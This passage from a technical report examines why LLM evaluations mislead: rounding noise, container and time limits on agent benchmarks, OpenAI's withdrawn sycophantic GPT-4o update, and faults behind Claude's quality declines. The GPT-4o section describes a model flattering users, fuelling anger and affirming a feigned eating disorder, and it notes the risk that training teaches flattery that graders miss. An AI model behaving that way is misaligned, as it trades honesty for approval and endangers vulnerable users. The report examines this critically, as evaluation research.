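Repeated sampling is enough when a team wants to know how often something happens. Chat services usually choose tokens partly at random, so their answers already vary, and rounding adds little to that variation. A count of failures in separate conversations includes any that rounding causes. The earlier estimate of 235,000 turns per version therefore still holds, provided that the test runs under the same mix of loads as the service.

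Repeated runs can reveal noise only if something varies between them. A team that switches off random sampling and runs a prompt ten times on an idle server may get the same answer each time and wrongly conclude that there is no noise. Yuan and colleagues recommend leaving sampling on, running the test several times and reporting the spread. Teams that can do only one run without sampling should use 32-bit numbers, which greatly reduce the differences between runs but roughly double the time and memory needed.

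When comparing two models, it also helps to give both the same questions and average several answers to each. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) estimates that a difference on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, must reach about 11 points to be statistically significant if the comparison ignores which questions each model got right. Comparing the models question by question lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4. Batch invariance can't replace this averaging because, although it would make each model's answer repeatable, that answer might be unusually good or bad for the model.

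Exact repeatability is more useful when a single difference matters. If engineers change only the scheduling software, the model's answers should stay the same, and with repeatable output any difference points to a fault. Without it, they would have to find the fault among harmless rounding changes. An outside auditor may likewise need to confirm that a company's model really gave a particular answer. Agents are another case, because their output triggers actions. Qi and colleagues found that changing the batch altered the command that a model wrote in two of 188 tests, and such a change could send the hotel booking to the wrong date. (Memory limits can also change agents' scores, without any rounding.)

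A team investigating a harmful answer from a live service can reproduce it exactly only if repeatable mode was already on when the user sent the request. Leaving it on for everyone would slow the whole service, and LLM-42 can limit the slowdown only if the team knows in advance which requests will matter. The team can instead feed the logged conversation back to the model and calculate how probable each token of the harmful answer was, then sample new answers to estimate how often the problem occurs.

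## How memory limits and traffic change coding agents' scores

A coding agent is a language model that completes tasks by running commands on a computer. Testers usually run each attempt in a container, an isolated environment with its own share of a machine's memory and processors. An agent's score depends on the model, the container, and how quickly the service returns the model's replies. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, from February 2026, measures how much the container affects scores.

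### One model under six resource limits

Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Anthropic's scores didn't match the public leaderboard, and container errors ended as many as 6% of the tasks. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's software guaranteed each container that amount and killed it as soon as it used more. The leaderboard ran on another company's containers, which could temporarily exceed that amount.

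Anthropic then tested one Claude model under six settings, from strict limits to none, with the same tasks and the same agent software.

| Resource limit | Attempts ending in an infrastructure error | Change in score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exactly the recommended amount | 5.8% | – |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | about +2 points (within noise) |
| None | 0.5% | +6 points |

Errors fell by 5.3 points in total and the score rose by 6, but the higher score doesn't seem to come simply from the agent finishing attempts that used to crash. Up to three times the recommended amount (the middle row), errors fell by 3.7 points, but the rise in the score was small enough to be chance (p = 0.40). This suggests that most of the attempts that crashed under the strict limits would have failed anyway. Above that level, errors fell by only another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4, because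 the agent could solve new tasks by installing large packages, starting demanding processes and running test suites that need a lot of memory.

One task, bn-fit-modify, involves fitting a Bayesian network, which describes how several variables depend on one another. Some models begin by installing the usual Python packages for data analysis. This works under generous memory limits, but under tight ones the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any code for the task. Other models write the mathematics themselves with Python's built-in tools, which takes much less memory. Which approach succeeds depends on the limit, so a test with tight limits partly measures how little memory an agent uses.

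The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where agents fix reported bugs in real software. These tasks need less memory. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each, and scores were 1.54 points higher with five times the memory.

Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both a guaranteed allocation, which the machine reserves for the task's container, and a kill limit, above which the software ends the attempt. If both are 2 GB, a momentary rise to 2.1 GB ends the attempt. With a kill limit of 6 GB, the attempt continues, but the agent still can't use unlimited memory. To choose the gap between the two, a team runs the benchmark at both levels and checks that the scores differ by no more than noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a kill limit of three times the guaranteed allocation met this condition.

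A small experiment satisfies this rule more easily than a large one, because almost any difference is within the noise when there are few attempts. A team would do better to decide beforehand how large a difference it can accept, then run enough attempts to rule out a larger one.

### More models, and the effect of time limits

Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, ran 13 commercial models on Terminal-Bench 2.0 five times each with the benchmark's limits, and again without limits on memory or the agent's time. The gains ranged from less than one point to almost twelve. These are five of the models:

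| Model | With limits | Without limits | Gain (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.9% | 83.1% | 9.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.6% | 43.4% | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.1% | 76.0% | 3.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 62.7% | 74.6% | 11.9 |
| GPT-5.2-codex | 68.8% | 73.7% | 4.9 |

GPT-5.2-codex led GPT-5.2 by six points with the limits but trailed it by one point without them. Each score is uncertain by about four points either way, so chance may explain the change in order. But the models' unequal gains from removing the limits suggest that a team can't correct for resource limits by adding the same number of points to every score.

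The experiment removed both kinds of limit at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that time matters a great deal. In the paper's tests of a corrected version of the benchmark, more than half of the failed attempts had run out of time. The researchers also ran GPT-5.4 with two sets of agent software, OpenAI's Codex and the benchmark's own Terminus-2. Codex scored about 20 points higher at the normal time limit, but the gap closed when both had up to 32 times as long, so Codex's advantage was mostly speed rather than an ability to solve more tasks.

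### What to do with crashed attempts

Researchers disagree about how to score an attempt that ends in an infrastructure error. Gupta and colleagues count it as a failure. *MemDev-Bench* (2026) runs it again, while *SpecPath* (2026) excludes it and reports the number of exclusions. If an agent succeeds in 60 of 100 attempts, fails in 34 and hits infrastructure errors in 6, it scores 60% if the tester counts the errors as failures and 64% (60 of 94) if the tester excludes them.

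Excluding crashed attempts is reasonable if a machine failed for some unrelated reason. It is misleading if the agent caused the crash by using too much memory, because most of the discarded attempts would have failed. Repeating such attempts until one finishes is similarly misleading because it gives the agent extra chances on the tasks it handles worst. In an alignment evaluation, if a container crashes while the agent is still installing packages, the agent has had little opportunity to misbehave, so counting the attempt as good behaviour would make the model look safer than it is.

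### Does the time of day matter?

Anthropic also noticed that agents' pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because the model's response times changed with traffic and incidents. It had not formally measured the effect.

Heavy traffic can plausibly lower an agent's score on any test with a time limit. Suppose an agent has an hour for a task, spends 20 minutes running commands and needs 100 replies from the model. If each reply takes 20 seconds, it finishes in 53 minutes. If heavy traffic raises this to 30 seconds, it needs 70 minutes and fails, even if every reply is the same. Gupta and colleagues found signs of this in their logs, where slow replies and repeated requests used up time meant for the task. Running several attempts on one machine also slowed them down, because they shared a network connection and nearly every task requires downloading software.

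There is little direct evidence that agents' scores follow a daily pattern. *Agents of Discovery* (2025) reports running GPT-4.1 agents over five days, including a weekend. Responses were faster at the weekend, but average results were fairly stable. Those averages left out failed runs, so they would not show the effect of runs failing because of a time limit.

In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) asked GPT-4o the same physics question ten times every three hours for about three months. They attribute about 20% of the variance in the averages of each set of ten answers to daily and weekly cycles, and suggest that the provider may save computation at busy times in ways that make answers worse. This mechanism differs from Anthropic's, because their test had no agent that could run out of time.

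The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks. Tschisgale and Wulff tested nearly 90 frequencies, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm. They found six significant results, but chance alone would produce about four. Individual answers had a standard deviation of 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1, so averages of ten answers would have a standard deviation of about 0.082 by chance (0.26/√10). The published figures imply an actual value of about 0.083, which leaves little variation for a real rhythm to explain. A more convincing study would run an agent benchmark at all hours, through a public service and on a private server, and record response times along with scores.

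### How much scores vary by chance

Agents' scores also vary between runs with identical settings. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three models with two sets of agent software on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug-fixing problems. They ran each of twelve configurations ten times, for 60,000 attempts in total. The gap between a configuration's best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points.

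Switching off random sampling didn't remove the variation, partly because rounding changes with batch size. In one pair of attempts without sampling, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens. Then one attempt continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first attempt searched a single file and put the new code in the wrong place. The second searched a whole directory, found the right place and solved the problem.

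If single runs have a standard deviation of σ and a team wants to detect a difference of d between two agents, the number of runs it needs for each agent is

n = 2(z₁ + z₂)²σ² / d²

where z₁ and z₂ have the same meaning as in the formula for canaries. The median standard deviation in the study was 1.5 points, so detecting a two-point difference takes nine runs of each agent and detecting a one-point difference takes 36.

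Terminal-Bench 2.0 has only 89 tasks, so its scores should vary more than those on SWE-bench Verified. If its tasks were as unpredictable as SWE-bench Verified's, the standard deviation would be about 3.6 points (1.5 × √(500/89)), and detecting a two-point difference would take about 50 runs of each agent. Published scores typically come from far fewer runs. According to Buchanan and colleagues, the score Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.6 was averaged over 5 to 15 attempts per task, started at different times, with a kill limit of three times the guaranteed resources.

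As with server load, more runs don't remove the effect of a different memory limit. Anthropic therefore advises scepticism about leaderboard leads of less than three points unless the testers have published their resource settings and those settings match.

### Terminal-Bench changes its limits

In May 2026, the Terminal-Bench team released version 2.1 of the benchmark, which corrected 28 of the 89 tasks. Eight of those 28 had provided too few resources for at least one valid solution to finish reliably. Buchanan led the update, which generally raised the memory, time or number of processors to at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and the grading program needed.

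Claude Opus 4.6 gained about 12 points with Anthropic's agent software, the largest rise among the agents tested. But this is poor evidence of how resources affect scores, because the update also corrected instructions and fixed grading programs that had rejected valid solutions. Five tasks with such repairs accounted for about 63% of the total change in pass rates on the corrected tasks.

For three tasks, the update changed only the resources. The average pass rate rose from 75% to 87% on a password-cracking task that received more memory and time. On the other two, which received more memory but no extra time, it rose from 15% to 18% and from 8% to 10%. Gupta and colleagues found that agents could reliably solve both with no limits on memory or time. The extra memory may have been too little for the methods agents prefer, or time may have been the main obstacle.

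For version 4.0, released later in the year, the Terminal-Bench team followed Anthropic's method. They ran the tasks with plenty of spare resources, then chose settings that didn't affect the results. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which the strongest models rarely or never reach. The team also treats any change in an agent's resources as a new version of the benchmark, so testers have to rerun their agents.

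Starting from generous limits may lead to a different setting than starting from strict ones. In Anthropic's experiment, a team that loosened strict limits and stopped before the score clearly rose would choose three times the recommended resources. A team that started with no limits and tightened them, stopping before the score fell, would choose more, because the score kept rising as resources increased past that level. The higher setting better measures what an agent can do with plentiful resources, but it measures efficiency less well, because with eight hours available, an agent that takes six hours gets the same credit as one that takes ten minutes.

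The difference matters to users, who pay for the computing and wait for the result. In June 2026, the Terminal-Bench team also released a set of larger challenges with no limits on memory, processors or time. Agents often ran a complete test suite lasting more than 20 minutes when a few targeted tests would have been enough.

### Dedicated test hardware

An AI company can avoid most of the effects of traffic by running its tests on machines that serve nobody else, so that the load is the same for every model. Outside testers usually have to use the public service or another company's copy of the model. When Epoch AI, a research group, ran several open models through different providers, some providers refused requests because of rate limits, and others returned empty or incomplete answers. Every model's score varied between providers, but Epoch AI had deliberately counted these errors as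 wrong answers, which it normally avoids doing in its published scores.

Dedicated machines are the right choice for testing whether a new model is better than the old one. But a steady score from a fast, quiet server may overstate the performance users get at busy times, and the test will miss any fault that exists only in the live service. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes OpenAI's investigation after users complained that Codex had become worse. OpenAI tested each type of hardware in the live service, found that some older machines performed slightly worse, and removed them. A test cluster of only newer machines would not have revealed the problem.

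The team also analysed whether users kept using Codex from hour to hour, accounting for the time of day, the hardware and other factors. The analysis gave some support to the finding about older machines, but the report mentions no time-of-day effect. For the investigation, OpenAI moved all its employees to the same setup as outside users so that they would run into the same faults.

A company can run the same tasks on dedicated machines and through the public service, spreading the public runs over the day and week. If the public score is lower, the company can check the logs to see whether the agent ran out of time, lost its container or received worse replies. Repeating the public runs without a time limit would help separate slow replies from bad ones. The company should still report the score with the normal limit, because users also give up on an agent that takes too long.

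## The GPT-4o update that passed its live test

Equal memory limits and repeated runs make a measurement more accurate, but they don't help a team measuring the wrong thing. In April 2025, OpenAI tried a new version of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time, on a small group of users. They liked it, so OpenAI released it to everyone. It withdrew the update within days because the model was sycophantic, meaning it sought users' approval at the expense of honest and useful answers.

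OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model had not only flattered people but also fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg in which a user feigned an eating disorder and asked for affirmations. ChatGPT replied, "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew."

### How the update reached everyone

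OpenAI trains its updates partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals to score the model's replies. The April update combined changes to how OpenAI used feedback, memory and recent data, each of which had looked beneficial separately. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

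Before release, OpenAI tested the model on mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Experienced staff also talked to each candidate model at length, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check". The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, and OpenAI used its tests for deception mainly to track progress. No release test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged it.

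The A/B test recorded ratings, preferences between paired answers, and usage. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that OpenAI tested a handful of versions on users. Users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back daily. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought that HH felt off, because it prolonged conversations and praised the user too readily.

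OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. By Sunday it had decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account of the episode.

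### Why a sound experiment gave the wrong answer

The A/B test may well have measured approval correctly. The trouble is that people approve of flattery. As a simple model, let u be how useful the replies are and f how flattering they are. Suppose that approval is A = u + af and the real benefit to users is B = u − bf, where a and b are positive. The test estimates the change in approval, ΔA, but the team needs to know the change in benefit, ΔB. The error is

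ΔA − ΔB = (a + b)Δf

Suppose an update is one point more useful, and its extra flattery adds two points to approval but does four points of harm. Approval in the test will rise by three points even though users are three points worse off.

This error differs from sampling error, which shrinks as the test grows. If about 70% of users approve and each gives one rating, increasing each group from 10,000 to a million users narrows the margin of error from about 1.3 points to 0.13. The larger test would only make the team more confident in the misleading gain. The error also differs from interference, because it would remain even if neither group affected the other.

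Interference may have contributed, though. Someone in a small test whose business idea ChatGPT calls brilliant can't easily tell that it is praising everyone else's ideas too. After a full release, people can compare replies, and the praise probably loses some appeal. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that users noticed flattery partly by comparing ChatGPT with other sources and with its own earlier versions. But the complaints in April came from OpenAI's most vocal users, so average approval may have stayed high.

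The test was also a poor check on this update because OpenAI had used the same kind of rating in training. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings should do well in a test that counts them, whether it earns them by being useful or by flattering people. Schultzberg's rule for skipping A/B tests, described earlier, treats the A/B outcome as what the team cares about, but here the outcome was only a stand-in for that.

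Daily return, the other measure that favoured HH, has a similar weakness. In a month-long study that OpenAI ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), 981 people used ChatGPT every day. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Lonely people may talk to ChatGPT more, so this doesn't show that heavy use caused these outcomes. Either way, a team can't treat rising use as evidence that users are better off.

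Like a canary analysis, the A/B test only compared one version with another. HH was probably compared with GG, a March update that OpenAI restored after withdrawing HH. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, which would include GG. A test against GG could at best have shown how much worse HH was, not whether GG was acceptable.

Even if it had measured the right outcome, a small test could have missed harm to vulnerable people because of sampling error. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, whatever the cause. By the formula used earlier for canaries, a test would need about 34,000 users per group to detect a doubling of that rate and about 2.4 million to detect a 10% relative increase.

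### Favourable numbers against testers' unease

The GPT-4o update had good test results, but some expert testers were uneasy about it. OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. Willison (2025) thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the evaluations and A/B tests over the testers' "vibe checks".

Accounts differ on how specific the testers' warning was. OpenAI says sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for tone had created a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review.

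A company has good reasons not to let such impressions block a release. The testers are few, they differ from ordinary users, and they may dislike any change to a style they helped design. Users can also reasonably object when a company decides they shouldn't have what they prefer. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less flattering GPT-5 in August 2025, some users complained that the new model was colder and that they had lost a friend.

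The case for a veto rests mostly on the unequal costs of the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that the testers have noticed a serious problem, L the cost of releasing a harmful update and D the cost of delaying a harmless one. Holding the release is better if pL > (1 − p)D, or equivalently if

p > D / (D + L)

If a harmful release is nine times as bad as a needless delay, the threshold is 10%. Suppose that one update in twenty has a serious problem, and that testers feel uneasy about 80% of the bad updates and 20% of the good ones. When testers feel uneasy, the probability p that the update is bad is then about 17% (0.04 / 0.23), which is above the threshold, so OpenAI should wait. Waiting whenever testers feel uneasy would delay 23% of all updates, and about five in six of those delays would be unnecessary.

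A favourable A/B test result should not reduce p much when the suspected fault is flattery, because a flattering update would pass at least as easily as a good one. The same result would be much better evidence that the model had not become rude.

A veto can also be short. OpenAI could have held the update while it wrote some test conversations and measured how often each version flattered the user. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, and that OpenAI was already working on its own. A short delay would avoid most objections to a veto, since the testers would decide only what to measure next.

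### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI said it would treat deception and problems with personality or other behaviour as possible reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B test looked good. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing and announce even subtle updates. It also planned to sometimes let volunteers try a model before release, in an "alpha" phase, and to give long-term satisfaction more weight when it used feedback.

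The GPT-5 system card reports measurements of sycophancy both before release and on live traffic. On a fixed set of messages that might provoke sycophancy, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's fast model scored 0.052, which is 64% lower. The slower reasoning model scored 0.040. In early A/B tests, OpenAI graded a random sample of replies and found sycophancy 69% less common with the fast model for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

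This live test came much closer to measuring what had gone wrong in April. But OpenAI reported only relative reductions, without the underlying rates or any margin of error. A 75% reduction could mean a fall from 20% of replies to 5%, or from 2% to 0.5%.

OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in GPT-5's training, which brings back the problem of the thumbs-up ratings in a milder form. In *GPT-5s Are Alive*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz worries that such training will eventually teach models to flatter in ways that people don't notice. If the grader also fails to detect the flattery, the score will keep improving. Occasional checks by people who haven't seen the training criteria would help catch it.

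Later system cards focused on related harms. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) described work with more than 170 mental health experts, and OpenAI then added tests of mental health and emotional reliance (unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT) to its standard safety checks. OpenAI reported live results in its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026).

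| Model and date | Sycophancy figures | Other harms checked in live tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Before release: 0.145 to 0.052. Live: down 69% and 75% | No figures for emotional reliance |
| GPT-5.1, November 2025 | None | Mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm; mostly low statistical confidence |
| GPT-5.3 Instant, March 2026 | None | Self-harm; no increase observed |
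| GPT-5.5 Instant, May 2026 | None in the safety results | Self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance; no increase observed |

The two kinds of test sometimes gave different results. GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor on emotional reliance in the prepared conversations but clearly better in live use. OpenAI explains that the prepared conversations are long and close to a worst case, and that live tests give imprecise results because the harms are rare and the tests small. GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse on emotional reliance in both, though the live result was uncertain. OpenAI released it anyway and said it would investigate. The release was consistent with the promise made in May, which left room for judgement, but it shows that a warning sign alone may not stop a release.

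*Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) gives independent figures for how often a model reverses its stance on a topic. The rates for 17 models ranged from 5.3% for Gemini-3-Flash to 55.7% for Mistral-7B, a small open model, and averaged 12% for the GPT models. These figures aren't comparable with OpenAI's, because a model could rarely reverse its stance and still call every business idea brilliant.

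### Testing a harmful trait on users

The people in the A/B test received a model that could encourage delusions or self-destructive behaviour, and OpenAI does not report asking for their specific consent. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, three of whom died. HH was in general use for only a few days, so it probably played no part in most of these cases, but they show that the possible harm was much more serious than annoyance.

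The argument for staged exposure is that somebody has to use a new version first. If OpenAI skipped the A/B test, it would expose everyone at once and learn less from it. Its staff also can't represent the full range of people who use ChatGPT. But with 500 million weekly users, even a 1% test would involve five million people, and OpenAI has not published the size of this one. The argument also assumes that harm to the first group will stop the release. In April, OpenAI released the update because the first group approved of it, so testing it on them first did not protect anyone.

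The argument for consent is strongest when a change might affect users' beliefs or mental health. Few people would expect to be asked before a test of a faster server, but users might well want to refuse a companion that agrees with everything they say. Users who don't know about the test also can't discount the companion's praise or watch for its effects.

Asking users for consent can distort a test. Volunteers for an alpha phase are likely to be enthusiasts, and people told that a test concerns flattery will look for it. Informed consent also requires the company to know the risk. In April OpenAI expected a fairly subtle update, so users would have learned little from a general notice about a new version. Volunteers may also enjoy flattery as much as anyone else, so their approval would be just as misleading.

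OpenAI could have tested for flattery without most of this exposure, because a grader can recognise unearned praise from the text of a reply without waiting to see how the user reacts. It could have run the candidate on stored conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that the company later did this for other kinds of misbehaviour before releasing that model. Emotional dependence, however, develops over weeks and depends on how the person responds, so studying it requires real users. The MIT study shows that OpenAI can recruit them openly and ask about their wellbeing as well as whether they liked the answers.

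## Two declines in Claude's quality that evaluations missed

OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o measured whether users approved of the model rather than whether it helped them. Anthropic's evaluations of Claude measured something better, the quality of the model's work, but still missed most of two long declines that users noticed. The causes were in the software around the model, and most affected only some requests.

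### Three faults in August and September 2025

Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, made by Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and sells it directly and through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in this serving system.

On August 5, the service began mistakenly sending 0.8% of requests for one model, Sonnet 4, to servers set up for a forthcoming version that could read a million tokens at once. On August 29, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, sent many more to the wrong servers. The share peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31.

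Some users were affected much more than these averages suggest. Routing was "sticky", so after one request went to a wrong server, the follow-ups probably did too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message misrouted. The share of misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. These differences could explain why some customers complained while others saw nothing wrong.

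On August 25, Anthropic installed a faulty configuration on the servers that use Google's chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so Claude might put a Thai greeting in an English answer or an obvious syntax error in code. The problem lasted three days for the Opus 4 and 4.1 models and eight days for Sonnet 4.

The remaining fault affected how Claude picks the next token. Claude chooses at random among the most likely tokens, which together usually account for 99% or 99.9% of the total probability. Sorting all the tokens across dozens of chips is slow, so Anthropic used a shortcut that finds the most likely ones quickly but may make small mistakes about the unlikely ones. A fault in the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, sometimes made the shortcut drop the most likely token. If the model gave "Paris" a 97% chance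 of being the next word and the shortcut dropped it, the software would have to choose from the other 3%.

An earlier workaround had been hiding this fault. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most likely token sometimes disappeared when random sampling was off, and they added the workaround to fix it. They later traced the problem to a mismatch in numerical precision. In late August 2025 they released code that fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer necessary. Removing it exposed the fault in the shortcut. The shortcut failed only with certain batch sizes and configurations, and turning on debugging tools could change its behaviour.

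The first complaints looked like normal variation in user feedback. By late August, developers were sharing many examples of poor answers, and The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports speculation that Anthropic was throttling Claude or had quietly changed the models. On September 9, Anthropic announced in its incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had resolved two faults. Three days later, it found that one of them had also affected another model, Opus 3.

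### Why an average hides a local fault

Before these releases, Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and speed measurements. Engineers also tried the new versions by hand, and a small canary group received them first. Anthropic says the evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. It also says it had relied too much on noisy evaluations.

A fault that affects few requests is hard to find even with a good evaluation. If a share f of requests goes to the wrong servers and accuracy there is d points lower, the average falls by f × d. Suppose that Claude normally answers 80% of test questions correctly and loses 20 points on the wrong servers. (Anthropic has not published the real loss.) When 0.8% of requests go astray, the average falls by only 0.16 points. By the formula used earlier for canaries, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80%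 chance of detection, the team would need the following numbers of requests:

| What the team compares | Difference to detect | Requests needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All requests before and after, 0.8% misrouted | 0.16 points | 980,000 per group |
| All requests before and after, 16% misrouted | 3.2 points | 2,600 per group |
| Requests on the right and wrong servers | 20 points | 80 per group |

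Splitting the results by server type reveals the full 20-point difference. At the 0.8% stage, the team would have to send about 10,000 test requests through the ordinary router for 80 of them to reach the wrong servers. Comparing the averages would take two million requests, about 200 times as many. Sending tests straight to each type of server would require fewer, but it would bypass the router, which was the faulty part.

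Splitting results by chip, model and region means more comparisons and so more false alarms, as with a canary's metrics. With 60 groups, dividing the 5% false-alarm risk among the comparisons solves this and raises the number of requests needed per group only from about 80 to 175. Knowing how to split the results is harder. The compiler fault depended partly on batch size, so even a breakdown by chip would have mixed good and bad requests.

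In that case, a direct check of the software may work better than an evaluation. Engineers could test whether the likeliest token is still among the candidates after the shortcut has run. One failure of this test proves that something is wrong, whereas one wrong answer proves very little about a model that gets 20% of questions wrong anyway. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a similar criticism from the programmer Mike Hearn, who saw no sign of proper unit tests (automatic checks of single pieces of code) and thought Anthropic was simply planning more evaluations. His criticism seems mostly fair, although Anthropic did add a check for unexpected characters. A unit test might also have missed the compiler fault, since whether the fault appeared could depend on the operations that ran just before or after the shortcut.

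### Three changes to Claude Code in spring 2026

Six months later, users complained again, this time about Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the decline to three changes in the agent software and says the API was unaffected.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long Claude thinks, from high to medium. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared to have frozen. The evaluations did show that medium effort was slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks, and Anthropic considered that a good trade. Users disagreed. Anthropic made the setting more visible, but most people kept the default, and the company reversed the change on April 7.

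A small average loss can still be a large loss for some users. If scores fall by 15 points on the hardest tenth of tasks and stay the same on the rest, the average falls by only 1.5 points, but people who use Claude mainly for hard problems will see most of the decline. Anthropic has not published a breakdown by difficulty.

The March 26 change applied to sessions left idle for more than an hour. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation so that it can see why it made each edit. The service also caches the processed conversation, but discards this cache after a period of inactivity, so it has to process everything again when the user returns. To reduce this processing, Anthropic wanted to delete the old reasoning once, when the user resumed the session. Because of a bug, the program kept deleting it on every later turn. Claude continued working with less and less record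 of why it had chosen its approach, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. Each deletion also made the cache useless for the next request, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits early. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

On April 16, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt limiting Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. During the investigation, engineers used a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did (ablation). One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the limit on April 20.

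A 3% drop on one of many evaluations could be chance, but that is less likely because the drop appeared in two models. Anthropic does not report how many evaluations it ran or the margin of error. If the drop was three percentage points from a success rate of 65%, a team would need about 4,000 attempts with each version to detect it reliably, or fewer if it compared the versions task by task.

The lower effort and the caching fault overlapped for 12 days, and the length limit began six days after the caching fix. Because the changes affected different users at different times, together they looked like one broad, inconsistent decline.

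### How other experiments hid the caching fault

Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and Anthropic's own use of the program all missed the caching fault. Most automated tests run a task from start to finish without an hour's break, so running more of them would not have triggered the fault. Anthropic calls idle sessions a corner case, but one user in a Hacker News discussion posted by mfiguiere describes often leaving sessions for hours or days before resuming them.

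When Anthropic's engineers tried to reproduce the problems users had reported, two unrelated experiments made this harder. One changed how the servers queued messages and ran only inside the company. Anthropic doesn't explain how it interfered. The other changed how Claude Code displays the model's thinking and happened to suppress the fault in most command-line sessions, so engineers could test the public version and see nothing wrong.

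In simplified form, a session resumed after an hour would behave like this:

| | Old display | New display |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without the caching change | Normal | Normal |
| With the caching change | Claude loses its reasoning | Normal |

An engineer with the new display will find no difference between the program with and without the caching change, and may rule the change out. A colleague with the old display will find the fault. Unless they compare display settings, the fault will seem random. The colleague might blame the old display, since switching to the new one makes the problem disappear. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one change depends on another.

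Assigning each experiment to users at random, independently of the others, makes comparing averages fair, but the average may still hide the fault. Suppose 80% of sessions have the new display and 5% resume after an idle hour. The fault will then appear only in resumed sessions without the new display, which are 1% of the sessions that have the caching change (0.2 × 0.05), so the team will again be looking for a tiny fall in an average.

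A team also can't test every combination of switches, since ten on/off switches have 1,024 combinations. Six well-chosen set-ups cover every combination of any two switches, but they could miss the caching fault, which needed three conditions at once: the caching change, the old display and an idle session. According to Tibo, OpenAI instead reduced the number of switches during its Codex investigation, removing more than 60 feature flags, which turn individual changes on or off, and working on removing 80 more. Having fewer flags makes faults easier to trace but leaves fewer ways to introduce changes gradually.

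When a user reports a problem, the quickest approach is probably to copy the user's whole set-up, including every experiment, and then change one thing at a time. But engineers can do this only if they know what the set-up was.

### What engineers may look at

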